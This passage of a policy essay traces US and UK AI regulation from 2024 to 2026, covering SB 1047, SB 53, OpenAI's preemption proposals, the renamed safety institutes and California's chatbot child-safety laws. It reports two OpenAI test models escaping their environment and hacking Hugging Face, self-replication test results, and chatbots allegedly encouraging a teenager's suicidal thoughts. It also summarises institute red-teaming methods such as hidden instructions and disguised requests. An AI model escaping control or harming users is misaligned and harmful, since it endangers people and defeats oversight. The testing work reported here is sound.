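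Anthropic concluded that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The company's statement made it harder to claim that no frontier developer could accept the bill, though it fell short of an endorsement.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems could do and that kept up with the technology.

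The point about small models supports a broader law, which the industry would have disliked even more. The point about use makes sense for a hiring tool, where the danger depends on how the employer uses it. It is weaker for bioweapons, because a general chatbot with the relevant knowledge is dangerous wherever a terrorist can use it. His request for more evidence was harder to answer in 2024, when the two institutes had not yet published a joint test.

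Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and he disagreed that the state had no role in addressing national security risks from AI. The veto therefore left room for another state bill.

### Testing in return for exemption

After returning to office, Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, answered a White House request for ideas by proposing a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and AI companies. A company would let a federal body, perhaps a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, examine its models. In return, the company would get classified information about threats, help with government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane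 gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule and acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

The proposed safe harbour depends on three claims. One is that federal testers know more than the states. That is true of weapons but matters little for most of SB 1047's duties, because a state lawyer can find out whether a company published its protocol, reported an accident or punished a whistleblower. California had also planned to use the institute's guidance, so it could have benefited from federal expertise while keeping its own rules.

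Lehane's second claim was that complying with many state regimes costs too much, and he counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) pointed out that federal preemption could eliminate them "instantly". The number of bills is a poor measure of cost, because many never become law and these covered subjects from deepfakes to biased software. Lehane first offered companies relief from all 781, but the liability protection he then described covered only frontier security, and the one bill he named in that area had already failed.

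A better argument for exemption is that if ten states each required a different audit and a different deadline for reporting the same accident, engineers would lose time they could spend fixing it. That would justify a common standard, but not an exemption that leaves a company with no binding standard.

The third claim was that companies need a reward for taking part. In an interview published by Insurance Journal, Lehane said that companies that volunteered their models should be spared "the state stuff". But OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in August 2024 without such a reward. An exemption would have rewarded OpenAI for what it was already doing, though it might also have attracted companies that had shared less, or persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to give deeper access.

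Lehane also tied the exemption to participation in testing, without specifying how early a company must hand over a model, whether its safeguards would be off, or what would happen if testers found something alarming. As written, a company could give the testers a week with a model, get a bad report, release the model anyway and still be exempt. The plan would also weaken the institute's bargaining position. Araujo and colleagues thought that companies cooperate partly because they fear tougher rules if they refuse, and the plan would remove some of those rules in advance.

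### The same offer to California

By the summer of 2025, Wiener had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and OpenAI brought a version of its offer to Newsom. In August, Lehane (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The state could agree to this without Congress because California can waive its own rules.

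The European half of the request was partly reasonable. Lehane said the code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, and filing the same information twice doesn't protect anyone. But California's Attorney General can't enforce a European code, and Lehane asked that companies be exempted once they signed it, before they had shown that they complied.

The federal half was much weaker, because a company could choose a non-binding agreement with CAISI instead of the European code. One critic, nomadsvagabonds, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, which seems fair for this half. Lehane also undercut the claim that companies need an incentive when he wrote in the letter that OpenAI had already "formally committed" to CAISI's evaluations.

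Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and its requirement to publish a safety framework has no exception for companies that sign such agreements. A month later, in a filing to the White House science office, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) again proposed that Congress override state laws on frontier safety for companies that partner with CAISI. This time he argued that the exemption would bring in more companies, which is a stronger argument than rewarding those that already take part. He proposed leaving child safety, AI literacy and job training to the states.

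In the filing, Lehane also wanted technical data that companies shared with CAISI exempted from freedom-of-information requests, though he wanted CAISI to report on its work every year. He argued that federal regulations "should not outpace consensus-based standards", which he described as still nascent. Under these proposals, state rules would be removed first, and federal rules would wait until experts agreed on standards.

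### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law follows the findings of a report he had called for, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) said the law would "both boost innovation and protect public safety". SB 1047's title had also referred to safe and secure innovation, but the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows that SB 53 imposes very different duties.

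| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety policy | Company writes and publishes it, and it must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company writes and publishes it, and must follow it |
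| Dangerous models | Illegal to release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Cloud companies | Must check large customers | No such duty |

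SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Each framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

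The provision useful to the institutes requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but doesn't require it to involve any. A company that excludes CAISI can comply by saying that no outsider was involved, although that might embarrass it.

The legislature also accepted the argument against a patchwork of rules within California. SB 53 overrides any city or county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

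The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. Breaking such a commitment, which before 2026 would have drawn only criticism and press coverage, could now violate state law. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, because SB 53 lists the topics a safety framework must cover but sets no minimum for what the company must do about them.

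New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 build on this model. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane credited California with the core disclosure rules and New York with showing that another state could adopt the approach. Illinois went further by requiring independent verification of key disclosures. This brought back a form of the audit that California had dropped from SB 53. A July 2025 version of that bill still included audits starting in 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

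### Why the companies' positions moved

SB 53 included much of what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, including safety protocols that companies design themselves, penalties for dishonesty and a 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. But it left out new liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring companies to follow the practices they declare, but those practices can still be weak.

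The cuts also removed most of what Meta had complained about. SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass tests that nobody has agreed on, and it creates no new liability for what others do with an open model.

They explain OpenAI's change less well. Kwon argued in 2024 that states should not regulate the national security risks of frontier models, but SB 53 regulates them, as SB 1047 would have. Yet by July 2026, Lehane was praising all three states and listing independent audits among the essential elements of a good law. If OpenAI had changed its position only because California dropped the more demanding requirements, it would have had no reason to welcome the return of audits in Illinois.

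In August 2026 OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" but asked California to go further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. The request followed an incident in late July, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The incident did not trigger SB 53, probably because the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

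The hack may explain the August request, but not the change of position, since Lehane had published his praise for the three states about two weeks earlier. OpenAI more likely changed its position because its alternatives had become worse. Congress had not passed the exemption, the states were legislating anyway, and three similar laws are easier to comply with than three different ones. The burden of SB 53 was also modest. According to its preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue and made less careful rivals do the same. Lehane still held to part of the argument from 2024, writing that states should not have to manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews.

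## 2025: the institutes are renamed and testing goes deeper

In the first half of 2025, while OpenAI was offering to accept federal testing in exchange for exemption from state law, the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain went first, on 14 February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

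### Britain drops bias and keeps most of the rest

*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* says the new name matwched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing", which was studying weapons, cyberattacks and threats to human control rather than ruling on free speech or on what counts as bias. Kyle argued that the change would also help the economy, because businesses only use technology they trust. He also reassured companies that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

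The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It said that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but it also quoted Kyle saying that AISI's work "won't change". Both could be true only if AISI had never focused on bias. Kyle told Parliament as much ten days later, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

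The founding plan doesn't support him. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests, including societal impacts such as biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) adds that AISI had invited grant applications on these subjects. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He didn't describe either as testing frontier models before release. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for these harms.

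Meyer also thought that AISI no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control. He was wrong about that. In his speech, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic", and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, includes it among six areas of risk. Compared with the 2023 plan, the agenda looks like this:

| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | Agenda of May 2025 |
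|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes |
| Crime in general | Mostly cybercrime | Separate area |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes, as "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, as "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes, as "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not among the six areas |
| Privacy | Yes | Not among the six areas |

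AISI also published work in the areas it kept. It built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. The report also covers models' growing ability to persuade people. In April 2026 AISI published research on reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

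In Britain, the renaming mostly changed how the government described the work. The real loss was the work on bias, discrimination and privacy, problems that an ordinary person is much more likely to face than a chemical weapon. Meyer read the change as part of an effort to align with President Trump. The timing makes this plausible, since that same week Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there "to talk about AI safety".

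### The American institute nearly loses its staff

The American institute was in more serious trouble. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving, and nobody invited its staff to Paris. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, leaving the institute "gutted".

The planned cuts would fall on employees still on probation, which typically lasts a year at American agencies. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Axios (2025) couldn't tell whether the administration was targeting the institute's work or just the people who were easiest to fire.

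The actual cuts were much smaller. In early March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that run the CHIPS programme, which subsidises semiconductor factories. Axios (2025) reported that none of those dismissed were technical staff, so the institute's testers probably kept their jobs.

The companies whose models the institute tested wanted it to survive. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* describes how groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were pushing Congress to fund it and make it permanent before Trump took office. On 10 March, trade associations including TechNet and the Software and Information Industry Association warned the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "downsizing NIST" would threaten the American industry's lead, according to a letter obtained by Axios (*Science and tech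 agency cuts spark industry pushback*, 2025). The letter came a week after the dismissals, so it can't explain why they were so limited. But agencies were about to submit plans for further layoffs, and Lutnick may have been open to persuasion. At his confirmation hearing, he had praised NIST's scientists and called for a "light-touch" approach based on standards (Meyer, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, 2025).

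On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to "preserve the AI Safety Institute" and build on the memoranda the institute had signed with companies. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to find out how dangerous the models were, and wrote that if the evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. OpenAI had different reasons for wanting an institute. It answered the same request for ideas with its proposed exemption from state law, and a company that argues for national testing instead of state laws is in a weak position if there is no national tester. Both plans needed a federal institute with competent staff.

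### Standards and innovation

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Although the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, he complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

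The politics of Biden's executive order explain the renaming better. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal that order because it "hinders AI innovation", according to The National (2026), and Biden's administration had also created the institute. Renaming the institute let the new administration keep the testers while rejecting its predecessor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had already planned to reintroduce a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

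The American institute's stated tasks changed more than the British one's. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the institute's three goals in May 2024: to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices, and support the organisations working on them. CAISI's list still included guidelines, voluntary agreements and model testing. Its new tasks were to assess how China and other adversaries were doing in AI, search adversaries' systems for back doors, and resist foreign regulation of American companies.

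CAISI was also to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its list did not include a model's ability to improve other AI models, which the institute had measured in 2024. This focus could leave out dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, such as a model escaping its developer's control, though CAISI is free to study risks that are not on the list.

NIST had already dropped other subjects from its instructions to the institute's outside partners, according to a WIRED report that EMEA Tribune also published as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, along with work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from. It asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias" instead. In July the White House told NIST to remove references to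 misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, as the text in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows. The US government was still concerned about bias, but by bias it now meant political slant more than discrimination.

Industry was pleased with the new name. BSA, which lobbies for software companies, expected CAISI to bring "clarity and consistency" to testing (BSA, 2025). Anthropic had not asked for the change. In July, it welcomed the White House plan's stronger safety testing and repeated that the country needed transparency standards for AI development.

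Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) called it a pivot away from public accountability and long-term risk, towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie was right about the testers' daily work. They had helped examine Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in the month of the staffing threat, and they were testing OpenAI's products within weeks of the renaming. But Carvao was right that the institute was now supposed to serve the industry, and promoting an industry conflicts with testing it when the tests find something companies would rather not hear.

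### What the testers found

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with both institutes on 12 September 2025. The tests went much deeper than those of 2024. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI a model without some of its guardrails and switched off individual defences on request, so that AISI could examine one layer at a time. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would have kept interrupting the tests.

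AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work for a whole range of forbidden requests. It attacked repeatedly, and OpenAI strengthened the defences between attacks. AISI reported monitors that failed to detect an attack, and gaps in OpenAI's product setup that could let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the software, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters.

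By the end of the testing, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. With bans switched back on, OpenAI would probably have removed a real attacker from the platform before the attack was ready. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved, but weaker evidence about how they would hold up against a patient attacker with many accounts.

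CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent began with two conventional software flaws that at first seemed useless because of other protections. The team then combined them with a method of misleading the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, so customers were exposed until OpenAI fixed the flaws, which it did within one business day of the report.

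Both institutes attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued testing afterwards. The testers misled early filters with hidden instructions and disguised harmful requests so that the filters didn't detect them. They also built software that strengthened weak attacks through repeated small changes.

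Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. It decided that blocking only the one universal jailbreak would leave similar attacks open, so it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class. Its account gives no dates for these fixes. When Anthropic published the account, it was still using the newest automated attack to improve its defences.

### Free repairs and no fines

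The companies had good reason to like this arrangement, because the testers reported flaws privately and nobody punished the companies for them. A regulator might have opened an investigation after discovering that a product on sale let attackers impersonate its users. OpenAI could instead, with some justification, present the episode as a success.

In 2024 the institutes had published their own reports on Claude and o1, but in September 2025 the public learned of the findings mainly from the companies responsible for the flaws. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* thanked both companies for their access and referred readers to their websites. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did much the same, and said CAISI's task was to "actively protect the private sector from AI security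 risks". The companies' posts gave a success rate only for the attack on ChatGPT Agent, so outsiders couldn't compare the two companies' safeguards.

Government testing also has commercial value for AI companies. When OpenAI first offered the American institute early access to its models, Schwartz wrote in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that a government "stamp of approval" would help the company win trust. Schwartz also warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

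### Can the institutes afford to be harsh?

An institute without legal powers needs a company's permission to test its next model. If the institute embarrasses the company over the current one, the company may offer less time, fewer documents or nothing. This can affect even honest testers, who might soften a finding, leave out the company's name, or wait to publish until the flaw is fixed. AISI's research agenda describes the institute as an "independent technical partner to labs", but it is hard to be fully independent when the labs can end the partnership.

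On the day it renamed AISI, the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services, and said it wanted more such deals with leading AI companies to speed up growth. The agreement gave the government another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whose models it was also testing.

Anthropic refused to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release in 2026, which shows that a company can withhold access. Ticong reports that only selected American organisations could use the model at the time. That restriction is a more likely explanation than resentment of AISI, so the case doesn't show that companies withhold access as punishment.

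There is also evidence that the institutes were willing to criticise. Kyle told the Munich conference that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. In 2024 both institutes had publicly reported that Claude's safeguards failed, identifying the model by name, and Anthropic responded by giving them deeper access the following year. AISI later published a cyber evaluation reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks.

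These examples vary in how much they harm the company. Kyle named no developer, so his criticism embarrassed no specific company. The GPT-5.5 result is alarming, but it is also a public statement that OpenAI's model is unusually capable, which some customers will take as a recommendation. The 2024 report on Claude is the best counterexample, though the institutes softened the criticism by noting that other companies' models had the same weakness.

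The dependence on access probably affects what the institutes publish more than how hard they test. A company benefits from severe private tests because it can repair the flaws AISI finds before criminals find them. The test attacks of 2025 were certainly tough. But a harsh public report on an unrepaired flaw can hurt the company, because it helps attackers and rivals and gives legislators a reason to act. Some secrecy about such flaws is justified, but it would also hide an institute's reluctance to offend. Neither the companies' posts nor the institutes' own accounts describe an institute publishing a serious finding over a company's objection, which would be the clearest sign that it could do so without losing access.

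## 2025–2026: overriding state laws, protecting children and spending on elections

OpenAI had offered to open its models to federal testers in return for relief from state safety laws. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered giving every AI company that relief without asking for testing in return. President Trump's tax and spending bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium was the top priority of big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

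### Child safety and the ten-year moratorium

The Senate's version would have required states that wanted extra federal broadband funding to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Some opponents had reasons unrelated to children. Senator Rand Paul thought states should be free to experiment, and Nashville's music industry wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of artists' voices.

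The moratorium's supporters found the argument about children harder to answer. Megan Garcia of Florida was suing the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In a letter quoted by PBS, she warned that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also worried that the moratorium threatened state child safety laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with her that shortened the pause to five years. According to the magazine Reason, the compromise also let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws, including those on child safety online, if doing so imposed no "undue or disproportionate burden".

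That exception was narrower than it sounds, because a law written specifically for chatbots is arguably not generally applicable, and a company could call almost any expensive safeguard disproportionate. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Within about a day, Blackburn abandoned the deal and sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025).

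Given the margin, nearly all of the moratorium's supporters must have voted to remove it. The vote therefore reflects the collapse of the deal more than senators' views on state AI laws. Child safety was probably the main reason the deal collapsed. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes a statement that Blackburn began with her work alongside legislators and parents. But opposition from 17 Republican governors would have been a problem for Cruz even if nobody had mentioned children.

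### What the December order could do without Congress

Five months later, the administration tried to restrain the states on its own. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complained that a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes was especially hard on start-ups.

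A president can't cancel a state law by signing an order, so this one relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force that would sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that they regulate commerce beyond their own borders.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose some of their broadband money, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
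- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers would draft a bill to override conflicting state laws, which only Congress could pass.

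The order also barred the draft bill from overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data centre matters, or how states themselves buy and use AI. Trump wrote that the national framework should "ensure that children are protected".

These exceptions apply only to the draft bill. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the commerce secretary from putting one on the list. Suing a state for protecting children would be politically foolish, so the child safety exception may protect more laws in practice than its wording covers, but no state could rely on that.

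The administration was more willing to let states legislate on child safety than on disclosure. The commerce secretary's list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the communications commission could end up replacing state disclosure rules entirely. This is strange if the aim was to reduce burdens, because disclosure rules are the mildest kind of binding rule, while a child safety law can ban a product outright.

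The White House also pressured individual legislators. In early 2026 it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI companies' political spending and won his race for the state senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Congress moved slowly on national AI rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a draft federal framework in the summer of 2026, but in September OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass rules before it adjourned, as The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports.

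### Two California bills about chatbots

State legislators had concrete reasons to write laws about chatbots and children. In California, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) lists his case among several. It also describes a letter that 42 state attorneys general sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others two days before Trump's order. The attorneys general complained of chatbots that groomed children, encouraged eating disorders and told children to keep secrets from their parents. Their requests included letting outsiders test products before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

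By then, California's legislature had passed two bills on companion chatbots, which the state defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Governor Newsom signed SB 243, written by State Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed AB 1064, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The definition covers products sold as artificial friends and may also cover ChatGPT and Gemini. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue.

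SB 243 mostly requires warnings and procedures. A company must have a protocol for keeping its chatbot from producing suicidal content and for referring users in crisis to help. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From July 2027, it must also send the state an annual report.

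The law's duties are modest, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed minimum matters because emotional harm is hard to measure in dollars.

Its main weakness is the word "knows", because a company that never finds out its users' ages has few duties towards children and therefore has a reason not to ask.

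AB 1064, by contrast, would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or violence or having sexually explicit exchanges. A company could have broken the law by offering such a chatbot, even if it had harmed no one. Because chatbots are unpredictable, no developer can show that its model would never produce a sexual reply, however hard a teenager tried to get one. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it might unintentionally bar minors from these products altogether.

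That was a reasonable reading of the text. But about two weeks later Character.AI, a companion chatbot company facing several lawsuits over harm to children, announced that it would bar everyone under 18. At least one company was willing to accept the outcome Newsom feared. Many teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a ban there would have been a much greater loss for both the company and its users.

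OpenAI had lobbied against AB 1064, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Less than a day after the veto, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults". The timing was bad, but the two positions are consistent if the company can reliably tell adults from children.

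### The ballot measure that never reached the voters

Californians can also make laws by ballot initiative, without the legislature. OpenAI announced an initiative on chatbots that would have written protections based on SB 243 into the state constitution. Senator Steve Padilla called it "cynically designed to hijack my legislation", because constitutional provisions are exceptionally difficult to change (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*). OpenAI would have accepted the existing law but made it very hard for legislators to go further.

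In early 2026 OpenAI reached an agreement with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064. In its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), the group had also applauded the Senate's rejection of the moratorium. Their joint measure was much broader, covering age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy and audits. In his office's release, *Senator Padilla Applauds Progress on Chatbot Regulations*, Padilla now spoke of a "significant breakthrough" but still wanted the legislature to act.

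Other advocates objected to the initiative. A coalition of child safety and technology groups published an open letter, dated 18 March, headed "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, later wrote that the initiative had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort. On 26 March, Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) backed new bills by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks.

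OpenAI lost control of the text, but the Assembly committee's analysis describes the new bills as building on the initiative's framework. The bills also added several provisions that a company would be unlikely to write for itself.

### What Adam's Law requires

The main bill, SB 1119, became known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. To establish users' ages, it relies on another California law, under which phones and computers will send apps an age signal. From 2027, parents setting up a child's device can enter the child's age. The device then sends apps only the user's age range, which is under 13, between 13 and 16, between 16 and 18, or adult. A chatbot company must request the signal and treat it as the main evidence of age, so it can no longer avoid its duties by not asking.

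From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. They must set protective defaults that only a parent can change, including limits on time and on what the chatbot remembers between conversations. The July 2026 draft set the time limits at one hour per conversation and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures against replies such as romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and manipulation that isolates children from family and friends, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. This requirement replaced AB 1064's ban, so a company whose chatbot sometimes produces such replies can still offer it to teenagers if its precautions were reasonable.

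A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July draft unless the legislature amended it, calling the duties too prescriptive and burdensome. The American Innovators Network objected to the costs for start-ups. Some of these complaints had merit. For example, the draft defined flattery as excessive if it was likely to impair a user's autonomy, and it isn't obvious how an engineer would test for that.

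The bill became milder during the summer. The July draft let families seek punitive damages and made companies send every audit report to the Attorney General. A later draft added a duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" to minors, a standard SB 1047 had also used. The legislature's summary of the final law, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), includes neither that duty nor punitive damages, and the Attorney General can get an audit report only on request and for cause.

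OpenAI endorsed the bill in a letter to Newsom on 28 August and announced its support publicly three days later, on the day the legislature passed it. OpenAI (2026) listed the provisions it liked, including age checks, risk assessments, audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. The list didn't include time limits or families' right to sue. OpenAI also defended memory, arguing that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can recognise worrying patterns. This is plausible, but memory also helps keep users coming back. In the company's public statement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) suggested that further study could "help improve key provisions", so OpenAI may ask for changes.

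Much of the law matched what OpenAI was already doing. The company had introduced parental controls after the Raine family sued, and had just launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies extra protections to users aged 13 to 17.

The Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September, along with a law that makes social media companies remove "addictive" features for users under 16 or keep those users out (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI had been careful to separate the two subjects, writing to Newsom that "AI is not social media".

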